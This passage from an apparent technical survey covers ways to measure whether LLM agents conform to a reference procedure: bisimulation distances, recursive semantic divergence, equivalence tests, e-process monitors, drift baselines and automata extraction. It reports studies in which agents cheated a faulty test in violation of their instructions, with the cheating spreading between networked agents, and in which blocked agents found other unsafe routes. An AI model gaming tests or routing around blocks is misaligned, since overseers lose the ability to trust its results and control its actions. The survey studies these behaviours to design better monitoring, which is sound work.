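Exact bisimilarity is too strict for probabilities estimated from a log. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that two states with identical transitions stop being bisimilar if their rewards differ by any amount. Small errors in estimated probabilities have the same effect. Even if an agent follows the refund reference perfectly, the chance that exactly 800 of its 1,000 runs end in a refund is only about 3 percent, so about 97 percent of the time the inferred chain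 would not be bisimilar to the reference. These errors matter much less with a bisimulation distance, since the chain inferred from a log with 790 refunds and 210 escalations is only 0.01 from the reference.

However, a tiny change in a probability can still make the undiscounted distance jump from 0 to 1. Suppose a monitoring agent should run forever without paying anyone, and the observed agent makes a payment with probability ε at each step. The distance is 0 if ε is 0, but it is 1 if ε is one in a million, because the agent will almost certainly pay someone eventually. Fatmi and colleagues give a similar example with coins, and another in which a fair coin and a very slightly biased one, both tossed forever, are at distance 1. So if a log happens to contain no payments, the distance computed from it could be 0 when the true distance is 1.

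The 2025 paper proves that the distance between two bisimilar states can't jump in this way if the states can be paired so that both end up in the same state with probability 1. The 2026 paper shows that this condition is also necessary, extends the result to states that are not bisimilar, and gives a polynomial-time test. An agent and its reference usually share only one state, the end of the run, so the condition for them is that every run ends.

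Agents with a step limit therefore pass, though the distance can still be sensitive to estimation errors. If each step's estimated distribution is within total variation ε of the true one, the undiscounted distance is off by at most ε times the number of steps. This error stays small for the four-step refund procedure, but in a run of 1,000 steps, errors of 0.001 per step could account for the whole distance.

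Discounting removes the jumps but gives little weight to late behavior. With γ = 0.9, the monitoring agent that makes one payment per 1,000 steps on average is only about 0.009 away from one that never pays. If a run first goes wrong at step 50, the mistake counts for about half a percent of its full weight.

Without a discount, the reward-based version has the further problem that differences in reward can add up to infinity. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) defines the distance as the value of a matching game in which the challenger collects the difference in reward each round. This definition is unique even when γ is 1. The paper proves that the distance is finite if, for every action, any two states have some chance of moving to the same next state. The distance can be infinite even in a process where every state is reachable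 from every other, because the challenger can keep switching sides to stop the two systems from meeting. If the challenger is not allowed to switch, the distance is finite in many more cases. These problems do not arise for a fixed policy whose runs all end within a step limit.

### Computing the distance and fitting a model to it

Bisimulation distances are stricter than total variation but easier to compute. Deciding whether the total variation distance between two Markov chains exceeds a threshold is hard, as the previous section described, but their bisimulation distance can be computed in polynomial time. This is because pairing the systems one step at a time splits the problem into a small one for each pair of states, while total variation depends on whole traces.

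For Markov decision processes, the maximum over actions makes the distance harder to compute. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) shows that the distance equals the value of a robust decision process, where an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set. Here the adversary picks the coupling. It follows that checking whether the distance reaches a given threshold is in NP, and that an algorithm called robust policy iteration finds the distance in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed.

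Pérez tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid game. With 25 states, the new method took 15 seconds and the standard one took 333 seconds. With 100 states, they took about 6.5 and 88 minutes. With 400 states, which make 160,000 pairs to compare, the new method ran out of memory and the standard one exceeded its two-hour limit. Automata inferred from agent logs are often much smaller, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. It could become one if the whole conversation were used as the state, because there would be many more states.

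In *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics*, Calo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a bisimulation distance to adjust a model so that it more closely matches a reference. Their method, D-BOT, uses sampled transitions to estimate the distance, calculates how small changes to the model's parameters would affect it, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. In one test, the reference was a random walk over 16 states with a drift of 1.5. The model's drift started at −2 and ended slightly above 1.5. In another test, D-BOT compressed 25 states into 5 and grouped them correctly.

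An auditor could use the same approach to fit a chain to an agent's transitions. But Calo and colleagues say their implementation handles at most a few hundred states, and the user has to specify in advance how different any two states are. Their experiments also used a formula that gives every transition a positive probability, so the fitted chain can't show that forbidden steps are absent. TraceToChain's smoothing has the same problem.

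### Recursive Semantic Divergence

*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to language-model agents without building an automaton. Its measure, recursive semantic divergence (RSD), estimates how much two runs of the same agent from the same starting point will differ.

The state is the entire history of the interaction, including every message, tool call and tool result. This avoids losing important information through abstraction. But a long history almost never occurs twice, so the analyst can't estimate transition probabilities by counting.

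RSD replaces the difference in rewards with a language model's judgment of whether two actions imply each other. The distance between them is 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 otherwise. For example, two calls to the same tool with equivalent arguments are at distance 0, even if the agent words the accompanying messages differently.

The distance between two histories is the expected distance between the agent's next actions, plus γ times the expected distance between the histories that follow. RSD draws the two futures independently instead of finding the best pairing between them, a shortcut from an earlier method called MICo. As a result, a history's distance to itself is usually above 0, and this self-distance is the RSD score. It equals the expected total disagreement between two independent runs from that history, with later disagreements discounted.

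To estimate the score, Abichandani and colleagues ran an agent 30 times on each of 13 airline tasks from tau2-bench, and 8 times on each of 29 tasks from ToolSandbox, a benchmark of everyday jobs such as managing a calendar. GPT-4.1 judged pairs of actions at the same position in two runs of the same task. They then trained a small neural network to predict the discounted disagreement (γ = 0.8) from the history. The trained network can score a new history without further runs.

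Because RSD pairs actions by position, it counts two contradictions if one run books a hotel and then a flight and another does the reverse, even if the order doesn't matter. An extra step near the start of a run also shifts every later action out of alignment with the other run.

The judge was fairly reliable on clear cases. It treated 97.6 percent of calls to the same tool with the same arguments as equivalent, and 93.9 percent of calls with different arguments as contradictory. It also treated all 695 pairs of calls to different tools as contradictory, which seems too strict if two tools can retrieve the same information. Other large language models agreed with it on at least 95 percent of pairs, but a smaller model built for such judgments agreed on only 41.6 percent.

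In theory, an RSD score of 0.1 means that the agent's next actions in two runs have at most a 10 percent chance of contradicting each other, and that at least 80 percent of the probability lies on actions that mean the same thing. The second guarantee requires a score below 0.25, but when Abichandani and colleagues measured RSD directly on two benchmarks, the lowest average for any model was 0.317. Both guarantees also assume a perfect judge, and with γ = 0.8, the error in the score can be up to five times the error in a single step.

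They then used RSD as a reward to train several versions of the Qwen language model to be more consistent. They tested each version on eight tasks per benchmark, with eight runs per task. The score below measures how quickly an agent makes progress. Its variation is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean.

| Benchmark | Model | Score before and after | Variation before and after |
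|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.27 → 0.34 | 0.90 → 0.44 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.54 → 0.56 | 0.38 → 0.28 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.41 → 0.45 | 0.74 → 0.66 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.76 → 0.74 |
| tau2-bench | Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.20 → 0.27 | 1.32 → 0.91 |
| tau2-bench | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.25 → 0.28 | 0.78 → 0.89 |
| tau2-bench | Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.63 → 0.69 | 0.44 → 0.36 |
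| tau2-bench | Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.48 → 0.43 |

Variation fell in seven of the eight settings, partly because it is divided by the mean, which makes an agent look more consistent when it makes more progress. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation, which fell by more than 10 percent in only three settings.

The direct measurements are also mixed. For Qwen-2.5-7B, training meant to lower the RSD score cut it from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox but left it practically unchanged on tau2-bench, at 0.873 before and 0.875 after. On ToolSandbox, the share of tasks the model completed on the first try fell from 29.7 to 25.0 percent.

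### From self-consistency to a reference

RSD compares an agent only with itself, so it can't show whether the agent does what it should. A refund agent that paid every customer without asking for confirmation would score 0, the best possible result. An agent that followed the refund reference exactly would score worse if its choice between c and e were really random, because two independent runs would differ in 32 percent of cases.

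Abichandani and colleagues acknowledge that RSD can't tell consistent failure from consistent success. In one tau2-bench task, training reduced both average progress, from 0.375 to 0.125, and its standard deviation, so the agent failed more consistently. They believe training didn't make agents fail every time because it began with a fairly competent agent. The test also left out tasks on which any of the compared models made no progress, so a model that always failed could not appear consistent.

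For RSD to measure distance from a reference, one of the two runs would have to come from that reference, which could be an agent the auditor already trusts or a set of recorded runs by human experts. It would also help to compare the two on the same history, by stopping the observed agent at each point and checking what the reference would do there. Otherwise the conversations diverge after the first difference, and later actions are no longer comparable.

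Independent pairing would still put a perfectly conforming agent at distance 0.32 from the refund reference at the choice between c and e. Subtracting half of each system's self-distance brings this to 0, but the corrected distance is very insensitive to rare violations. It is only about 0.001 for the refund log, where the agent skips confirmation after about 4 percent of lookups. The Kantorovich distance, which pairs the actions as well as possible, gives 0.04. Computing it requires several sampled actions from both systems at each history, which takes more work but is feasible for a short procedure.

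If the reference is a written procedure instead of another agent, it may permit several actions without specifying how often each should occur. The natural distance is then from the agent's action to the nearest permitted one. An unconfirmed refund would be at distance 1 every time, no matter how consistently the agent paid such refunds.

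## Choosing a tolerance

A measured distance doesn't settle whether an agent conforms. Someone still has to set a tolerance, the largest measured departure at which they will accept the system. It is tempting to pick one round number, such as a fitness of 0.95, but a single cut-off mixes up three quantities:

- Sampling error is the gap between the agent's true behavior and what a limited log happens to contain. It shrinks as the log grows.
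- Normal variation is how much the measure moves for a system that does conform, for example because the mix of customers changes from week to week. A larger weekly log doesn't remove it.
- The acceptable departure is the largest one whose consequences the owner can live with. This depends on what a violation costs, so nobody can estimate it from the log alone.

### Sampling error

The refund agent skipped confirmation in 40 of 1,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate is about 2.9 to 5.4 percent. A shop that tolerates a rate of up to 5 percent would therefore not have enough evidence to accept this agent, even though the observed rate is 4 percent.

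A log with no skips also leaves some uncertainty. As with the rare transitions discussed earlier, a violation with true rate p is absent from n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So 1,000 clean runs show only that the rate is probably below 0.3 percent, and the shop needs about 3,000 clean runs to conclude that it is probably below 0.1 percent. If one skip turns up, the same conclusion takes about 4,700 runs in total, and with two skips it takes about 6,300.

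The relevant sample size is the number of refunds, because each refund is an opportunity for a violation. Only 81 percent of the logged runs ended in a refund, so the shop would need about 3,700 runs to observe 3,000 refunds. At 100 refunds a week this would take 30 weeks, and by then the provider may well have replaced the language model.

### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that the agent matches the reference and rejects this assumption only if the log makes it implausible, which a small log rarely does. An agent that skips confirmation in 4 percent of runs has a 44 percent chance of producing 20 clean runs in a row, and 20 clean runs are compatible with a true skip rate as high as 14 percent. If "no significant difference" counted as conformance, a nonconforming agent would be more likely to pass with fewer test runs.

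An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the agent departs from the reference by at least a stated margin, and accepts the agent only if the log makes that implausible. In practice, the analyst calculates a 90 percent confidence interval and checks that all of it lies within the margin. (The figure is 90 percent because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5 percent error rate.)

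Suppose the shop allows the share of escalations to differ from the reference's 20 percent by up to 5 percentage points. The table shows three logs in which the agent escalated 19 percent of cases:

| Escalations | 90 percent interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 100 | 12.5 to 25.5 percent | no significant difference | equivalence not shown |
| 190 of 1,000 | 17.0 to 21.0 percent | no significant difference | equivalent |
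| 19,000 of 100,000 | 18.8 to 19.2 percent | significant difference | equivalent |

With enough data, the ordinary test rejects an agent for a difference that nobody cares about. The equivalence test gives more sensible results, but only because the shop has first decided which differences matter. For skipped confirmations, only an upper limit matters, so a one-sided test is enough. The calculation that led to 3,000 clean runs is a one-sided test.

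*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Bonakdarpoor and colleagues, 2020) presents a statistical test for a similar idea in systems that combine software with physical parts. Two systems conform approximately if they satisfy the same specifications with nearly the same probability. The researchers compared, among other things, the startup times of a full and a simplified model of a Toyota powertrain.

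### How much a conforming system varies

When an agent follows the refund reference perfectly, sampling error still produces some total variation distance from the reference, but in 95 percent of logs with 1,000 runs it will be below about 0.025. If the share of cases needing a human also varies from week to week, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the 95 percent limit rises to about 0.064. It would still be 0.059 if the shop logged 100,000 runs a week. With a tolerance of 0.03, the shop would therefore reject a conforming agent in many weeks, however much data it collected.

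The auditor can estimate this variation by measuring the distance for several logs from an already trusted system, collected under the full range of normal conditions. Conformal prediction turns these distances into a threshold. The auditor sorts the k distances from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. A new distance from the same source then exceeds the threshold with probability at most δ, whatever the distribution of distances. This requires at least 19 distances for δ = 0.05 and 999 for δ = 0.001.

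*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) uses this method to set an alarm threshold for robots from their successful runs. The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 50 scores and δ = 0.05, about one calibration set in 20 will give a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 9 percent or more.

The definition of a successful run also matters. An unconfirmed refund can still have the right outcome, so a shop that calibrated on outcomes alone could come to treat skipped confirmations as normal.

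The new runs must also come from the same source as the old ones. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes this assumption as hard to justify for deployed systems, because users adapt to earlier answers, tools feed results back into the conversation and providers update their models. A deployed agent's threshold therefore needs regular recalibration, but recalibrating on the agent's own recent runs could make a gradual decline look normal.

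### Repeated looks at a live stream

If a team tests a conforming agent every week at the 5 percent level, it has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing more often raises that chance. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied a common way to monitor a language-model judge, which is to rerun a significance test on a rolling window after each new observation. This method raised a false alarm on 75 percent of streams in which nothing had changed.

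A method called an e-process allows a check after every run. It works like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and keeps betting that the agent does not conform. If the agent does conform, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the fortune ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm at 1/α therefore has at most an α probability of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often it checks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor of this type, which bets on whether the scores so far look more like those of failed or successful runs.

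Suppose the claim is that the refund agent skips confirmation in at most 0.1 percent of runs, and the gambler bets on a rate of 1 percent. Each skip multiplies the fortune by 0.01/0.001 = 10, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. With α = 0.05, the alarm goes off when the fortune reaches 20, so two skips within about the first 180 runs are enough to trigger it. An agent that skips confirmation 4 percent of the time would trigger it after about 50 runs on average.

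This scheme reacts slowly after a long clean record. After 1,000 clean runs the fortune is only about 0.0001, and it would take six skips to set off the alarm. This is a problem if a model update can make the agent worse overnight. One remedy is to reset the fortune to 1 whenever it drops below 1, but then a false alarm will eventually happen, and the shop can only control how often. A higher alarm threshold always means fewer false alarms, but the monitor takes longer to detect a real change.

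If a language model judges the runs, an alarm may also come from a change in the judge. To check for this, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled examples. The agent can't affect these scores, so if they move, the judge must have changed. In the main configuration, this method detected a silent change of judge version in all 60 trials and never attributed it to the agent. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 trials.

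### Closeness in time and value

Engineers who build cars and aircraft also have to choose tolerances, because a real machine never matches its simulation exactly. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) calls two trajectories close if every point on one has a counterpart on the other that is less than τ away in time and less than ε away in value. The paper explains that checking the written specification is not enough, because much of a complex system's behavior is never specified, so a product can satisfy every rule and still do something undesirable. The same is surely true of language-model agents.

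*Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2015) uses a stricter measure that preserves the order of events. The measure stretches and compresses one trajectory's timeline to match the other as closely as possible. The distance is the largest shift in time or the largest remaining difference in value, whichever is greater.

If the refund agent's identity check and order lookup are two seconds apart, a three-second time tolerance without an order requirement would treat the swapped runs as conforming. The Skorokhod metric would not, because stretching time cannot change the order of two steps.

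Deshmukh and colleagues base the tolerance on how far an engineer can acceptably weaken the properties already verified on one of the systems. For example, if a controller has to settle within 10 seconds and its simulation always settles within 9, a timing error of up to 1 second is acceptable. This is a good method because it starts from a requirement, but it works only if the simulation meets that requirement with a margin.

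### Carrying a guarantee from model to system

*Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) defines (ε, δ)-conformance for systems with random behavior. Two systems conform if, given the same input, their runs are within distance ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Conformal prediction gives a suitable ε from pairs of recorded runs.

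Suppose a model meets a requirement with a score of at least c in 95 percent of runs, where the score could be the distance from the edge of a lane. Suppose also that the real system stays within ε of the model in 95 percent of runs. The guarantee carries over in three steps:

1. The model scores below c at most 5 percent of the time, and the two runs are too far apart at most 5 percent of the time, so at least one of these happens at most 10 percent of the time.
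2. In the other 90 percent of runs, the model scores at least c and the system is within ε of it.
3. If moving a run by ε changes the score by at most H × ε, the system scores at least c − Hε in those runs.

The result is useful only if Hε is smaller than c. In one experiment, Qin and colleagues compared two controllers for a simple simulated vehicle, using 3,000 pairs of runs. The first scored at least 0.30, H was 1 and ε was 0.71, so the theorem guaranteed only that the second would score at least −0.41. A negative score means the controller broke the requirement. The second controller scored at least 0.11 in 95 percent of runs, so the theorem held, but the guarantee was too weak to show that this controller was safe.

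A lane-keeping test had the same problem. The car had to stay within 2.25 of the lane's center, and ε was 1.88. The first controller would therefore have had to stay within 0.37 of the center, but most runs started further out than that.

A further difficulty with language-model agents is that a small change in a trace can greatly change its consequences. The trace v-l-r is only 1/4 away from v-l-c-r in normalized edit distance, but it issues the refund without confirmation. If a confirmed refund scores 1 and an unconfirmed one scores 0, H must be at least 4, and a tolerance of 1/4 then guarantees nothing. The total variation bound avoids this problem because it gives full weight to every forbidden trace, however close it is to a permitted one.

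Pairing independent runs causes the same problem here as it did for RSD. Qin and colleagues prove that two systems with identical distributions can fail the test. With a small ε, the refund reference would fail against its own copy unless δ were at least 0.32. Giving both systems the same cases helps only if the case determines the choice.

These guarantees cover the inputs the engineers sampled. Qin and colleagues also define a worst-case version for unknown inputs, such as attacks. To test it, they divided the vehicle's possible starting positions into 25 cells and ran 650 simulations in each. It's hard to see how anyone would divide up all possible customer messages this way.

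Some later work lets the tolerance vary with the situation. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a separate bound on the gap between two systems for each state and input, with a stated level of confidence. For an agent, this could mean a loose tolerance while gathering information and a tight one when it is about to pay someone.

### Separate limits by severity

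The refund log has an alignment fitness of 0.991, which would pass almost any cut-off. A shop can avoid this by setting a limit for each type of departure, based on how much harm it does:

| Departure | Limit | Refund log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund without confirmation | none observed, and a rate below 0.1 percent of refunds | 40 of 810 refunds | fails |
| Lookup before identity check | rate below 2 percent of runs | 10 of 1,000 runs, so at most about 1.7 percent | passes |
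| Change in share of escalations | at most 5 percentage points | 17.0 to 21.0 percent, against 20 percent | passes |

The other two results can't compensate for the failure in the first row. Using several tests doesn't make it easier for a bad agent to pass. If each limit has its own test with a 5 percent error rate and the agent must pass all of them, an agent that exceeds any one limit has at most a 5 percent chance of acceptance. However, a good agent has more chances to fail by chance, so the shop needs more data.

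"Zero tolerance" for a forbidden step can be a rule that the shop investigates every unconfirmed refund. It can also be a claim about how often the agent issues them, but then it can only mean that the rate is below some small number, because no finite log shows that the rate is exactly zero.

The shop could instead block forbidden steps while the agent runs, but this may not solve the problem either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews one study in which blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions left fewer than 5 percent of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The review gives very low certainty ratings to seven of the field's nine main claims, so the exact figures may not be reliable. Still, a shop that blocks a step should also track how many tasks are completed both safely and correctly.

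### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, builds the distinction between serious and minor violations into a formal definition. A contract has hard constraints, which the agent must never break, and soft constraints, which it may break briefly if it recovers. An agent achieves (p, δ, k)-satisfaction if two conditions hold over a session:

- With probability at least p, it meets every hard constraint at every step.
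- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints it meets drops below 1 − δ, the share is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses and says that 0.90 may be enough for agents that only give advice. Stating a probability is more honest than promising perfection, but 0.99 is not very strict for a hard constraint. At 1,000 sessions a week, it would allow 10 sessions with a serious violation each week. Supporting the claim also takes only 299 clean sessions.

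With 20 soft constraints and δ = 0.1, an agent can break the same two constraints in every step of every session and still satisfy the soft condition, because it meets the required 90 percent. A separate limit for each constraint would prevent this.

Bhardwaj argues that recovery makes a big difference over long sessions. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, and steps are independent, it gets through 100 steps without a violation only 37 percent of the time. If it recovers from 95 percent of violations, the probability that it recovers from all the violations in those 100 steps is at least 95 percent. But violations often cluster. Suppose they all occurred in 1 percent of sessions, with a violation at every step. The average compliance per step would still be 0.99, but 99 percent of sessions would have no violations to recover from. So the benefit of recovery could be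 much smaller than in the first example. Some mistakes, such as sending money to the wrong person, may also be impossible to undo.

The paper also proves a bound on how far an agent's behavior drifts. It assumes that drift grows at a constant rate α, that enforcement reduces it in proportion to its size at rate γ, and that random noise is added throughout. Average drift then settles at α/γ. This is a standard result for such processes, and it applies to real agents only if their drift fits these assumptions. The paper's drift score can't exceed 1, so the further result that average drift stays below 1 if γ exceeds α adds little.

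The experiments ran 1,980 sessions across seven real language models. Compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88 to 100 percent, so the lowest result is below even the looser suggested value of p. Agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This is to be expected, since an agent without a contract has nothing to check its behavior against.

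### Drift from an admission-time baseline

Another approach is to record how an agent behaves when it is first approved, then measure how far its behavior later departs from that record. Two proposals from 2026 do this, but neither has been tested on live language-model agents yet.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures, such as how often agents use each tool and how often humans intervene, into an Agent Stability Index between 0 and 1. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline, and an alarm goes off if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. All 847 workflows in the study were simulated, so the reported fall in task success from 87.3 to 50.6 percent is not evidence that real agents decline this much.

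A baseline of 20 interactions is also too small to include rare behavior reliably. Like other global scores, the index can stay high when one component drops sharply. The measure of the order in which agents use their tools makes up only about 8 percent of the index, so if it fell from 1 to 0 and the other measures stayed at 1, the index would be about 0.92 and would not trigger an alarm.

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a weighted average of the change in tool use, the average risk of the tools and the change in how deeply agents delegate tasks. The reference stays fixed after approval, which is an advantage. In simulations, a detector that compared the agent with its own recent history peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 as the drifting behavior became part of that history.

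Fernandez also proves that a monitor that only checks each action against fixed rules can't determine whether the overall pattern of behavior has changed. Fernandez says that every practical enforcement system works this way, but that seems too strong, because temporal-logic rules like those in AgentLTL can check the order of steps.

The choice of threshold is less convincing. In one simulation, the alarm threshold was 0.20, but the baseline already scored 0.15 because even approved tools carry some risk. The share of safe tools fell gradually from 75 percent toward 15 percent, and the score did not cross the threshold until 206 steps after the drift began. Fernandez also tested the method on a scripted stream of events and on an agent framework with a mock language model, but left live models to future work.

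Even with good data, a baseline of this kind measures change, not conformance. If the refund agent skipped confirmation in 4 percent of runs when the shop approved the agent, and kept skipping it at the same rate, its drift would be zero.

### When runs influence each other

The 0.1 percent bound from 3,000 clean runs assumes that the runs were independent. Runs may be far from independent when agents share a memory or see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

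A large count can be misleading. In the network experiment, Vaid recorded 3,055 agents on one of the two problems, and none of them cheated. The 3/n rule would put the rate of cheating below 0.1 percent. But on the other problem, the share of cheaters reached 30 percent in networks where honest agents stayed silent.

The count of 3,055 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Vaid counts each agent once per round over four rounds, and each network had 191 agents whose behavior wasn't fixed in advance, so the total corresponds to just four networks. If cheating either spreads through a network or doesn't start at all, the sample size is the number of networks, and four networks without cheating can't rule out that half of all such networks would contain it. The result also applies only to the one problem the agents worked on.

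Dependence is usually less extreme than this. For batches of m runs in which any two runs have correlation ρ, a standard approximation divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the shop's refund agents work in batches of 100 that share notes, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is then 10.9, so 3,000 clean runs count as about 275 independent ones and support a bound of about 1.1 percent. A bound below 0.1 percent would take almost 33,000 clean runs.

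The shop can estimate ρ by checking whether violations are concentrated in certain batches. If the log has no violations, the shop can't estimate ρ this way and would have to assume a value or collect runs from many separate batches. It should also test agents under the conditions they will work in. The model used in most of Vaid's experiments cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone, but 94 percent of the time in teams after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

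## Experiments on sequence models and trained policies with a known reference

A tolerance is only useful if the measure it applies to responds to real departures from the reference. This is hard to check on a deployed agent because nobody knows exactly how the agent behaves. Researchers therefore test their measures on neural networks trained on sequences from a formal system, such as a small automaton, a street map or the rules of chess. They know which sequences the formal system allows, so they can check whether a measure is correct.

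*What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) tested its instrument on a cellular automaton, for which theory predicts every cell, before applying it to language models. The results matched the prediction exactly on a ring of 4,096 cells over 1,500 steps. The paper argues that without such a check, nobody can tell a working instrument from one that is plausible but wrong.

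### States as sets of possible continuations

Many of these experiments rely on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which defines a state by what may still happen. Two histories are equivalent if the reference allows the same continuations after both. In the refund reference, c-r or e can follow v-l, but only r can follow v-l-c, so these histories lead to different states. As *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) explains, a finite automaton can describe a set of traces if and only if the number of classes of equivalent histories is finite. These classes are then the states of the smallest such automaton.

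Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, uses this idea to infer an automaton by making two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the system accepts a given trace. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and returns a counterexample if it isn't. The algorithm keeps a table with histories as rows and continuations as columns, and treats histories with identical rows as the same state. Each counterexample adds a column that separates states the algorithm had wrongly merged.

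For the refund reference, the finished table has 31 rows and 5 columns, so 155 entries are enough to identify all six states, including one for histories that have already broken a rule. Equivalence queries are harder to answer. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) cites a proof that membership queries alone can't identify the automaton in finite time. A tester who knows the target automaton, or a limit on its size, can answer equivalence queries exactly. Otherwise, testing gives only an approximate answer.

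### Automata extracted from recurrent networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L* to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state. The networks classified strings as valid or invalid, so they could answer membership queries directly. For equivalence queries, the researchers divided the network's internal states into regions, which gave them a second, rougher automaton to compare with the one L* proposed. When the two automata disagreed on a string, the researchers ran it through the network. If the network's classification contradicted the proposed automaton, the string was a counterexample. Otherwise, they split one of the regions.

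For networks trained on seven standard small languages, the method recovered the correct automaton every time, in under two seconds. In 36 of 54 experiments with random automata, it ended with exactly the language the network had been trained on.

The most interesting results came from networks that appeared to make no errors. One was trained to recognize simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the new method found that this network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which contain no @ sign. Random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds. For a network trained on balanced parentheses, the automaton built with random sampling was correct only to a nesting depth of 2, while the one built with the new method was correct to a depth of 8.

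A counterexample of this kind is strong evidence, since anyone can confirm it by running the string through the network. The extracted automaton is weaker evidence, because the two automata may agree and both still differ from the network. If a network had learned its language badly, the method usually produced a large automaton and ran out of time. Its last proposal for the email network had 134 states and classified the training strings almost at random. So an auditor could use this method to show that a network doesn't conform, but might not get a usable model of what it does instead.

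An automaton extracted from a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, may actually describe a different network. According to *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), the method in *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extracts the automaton from the imitation. The same objection would apply to an auditor who studied a copy of an agent that took less compute to run.

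### Legal next steps and an incoherent map

The simplest test of a sequence model is whether its next step is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can score well on this test while ignoring all earlier steps. Its example is a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. The test can also miss differences between positions, because two positions can allow the same next move and differ only in what is legal many moves later.

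Vafa and colleagues therefore look at longer continuations. The Myhill-Nerode boundary between two states is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from the other. They use it in two tests:

- The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both.
- The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's own boundary that is correct.

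A language model gives almost every continuation some probability, so a continuation counts as accepted only if each step has a probability above 0.01. Neither the compression test nor the distinction test is enough by itself. The random Connect-4 player accepts every continuation after every history, so it scores 1 for compression but 0 for distinction recall. It has the same weakness as the flower model, which fits every log.

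In one experiment, transformers were trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths on a map with randomly altered street lengths, or random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
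| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest-paths model found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time, but with forced detours at 1 percent of turns, only about two thirds of its routes remained valid. The random-walk model was much more robust, and 74 percent of its routes were valid even with random detours at 75 percent of turns. Yet the map implied by its routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

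They found a similar contrast in the board game Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games passed both tests and one trained on championship games did badly. They also gave large language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this score is weak evidence about current models.

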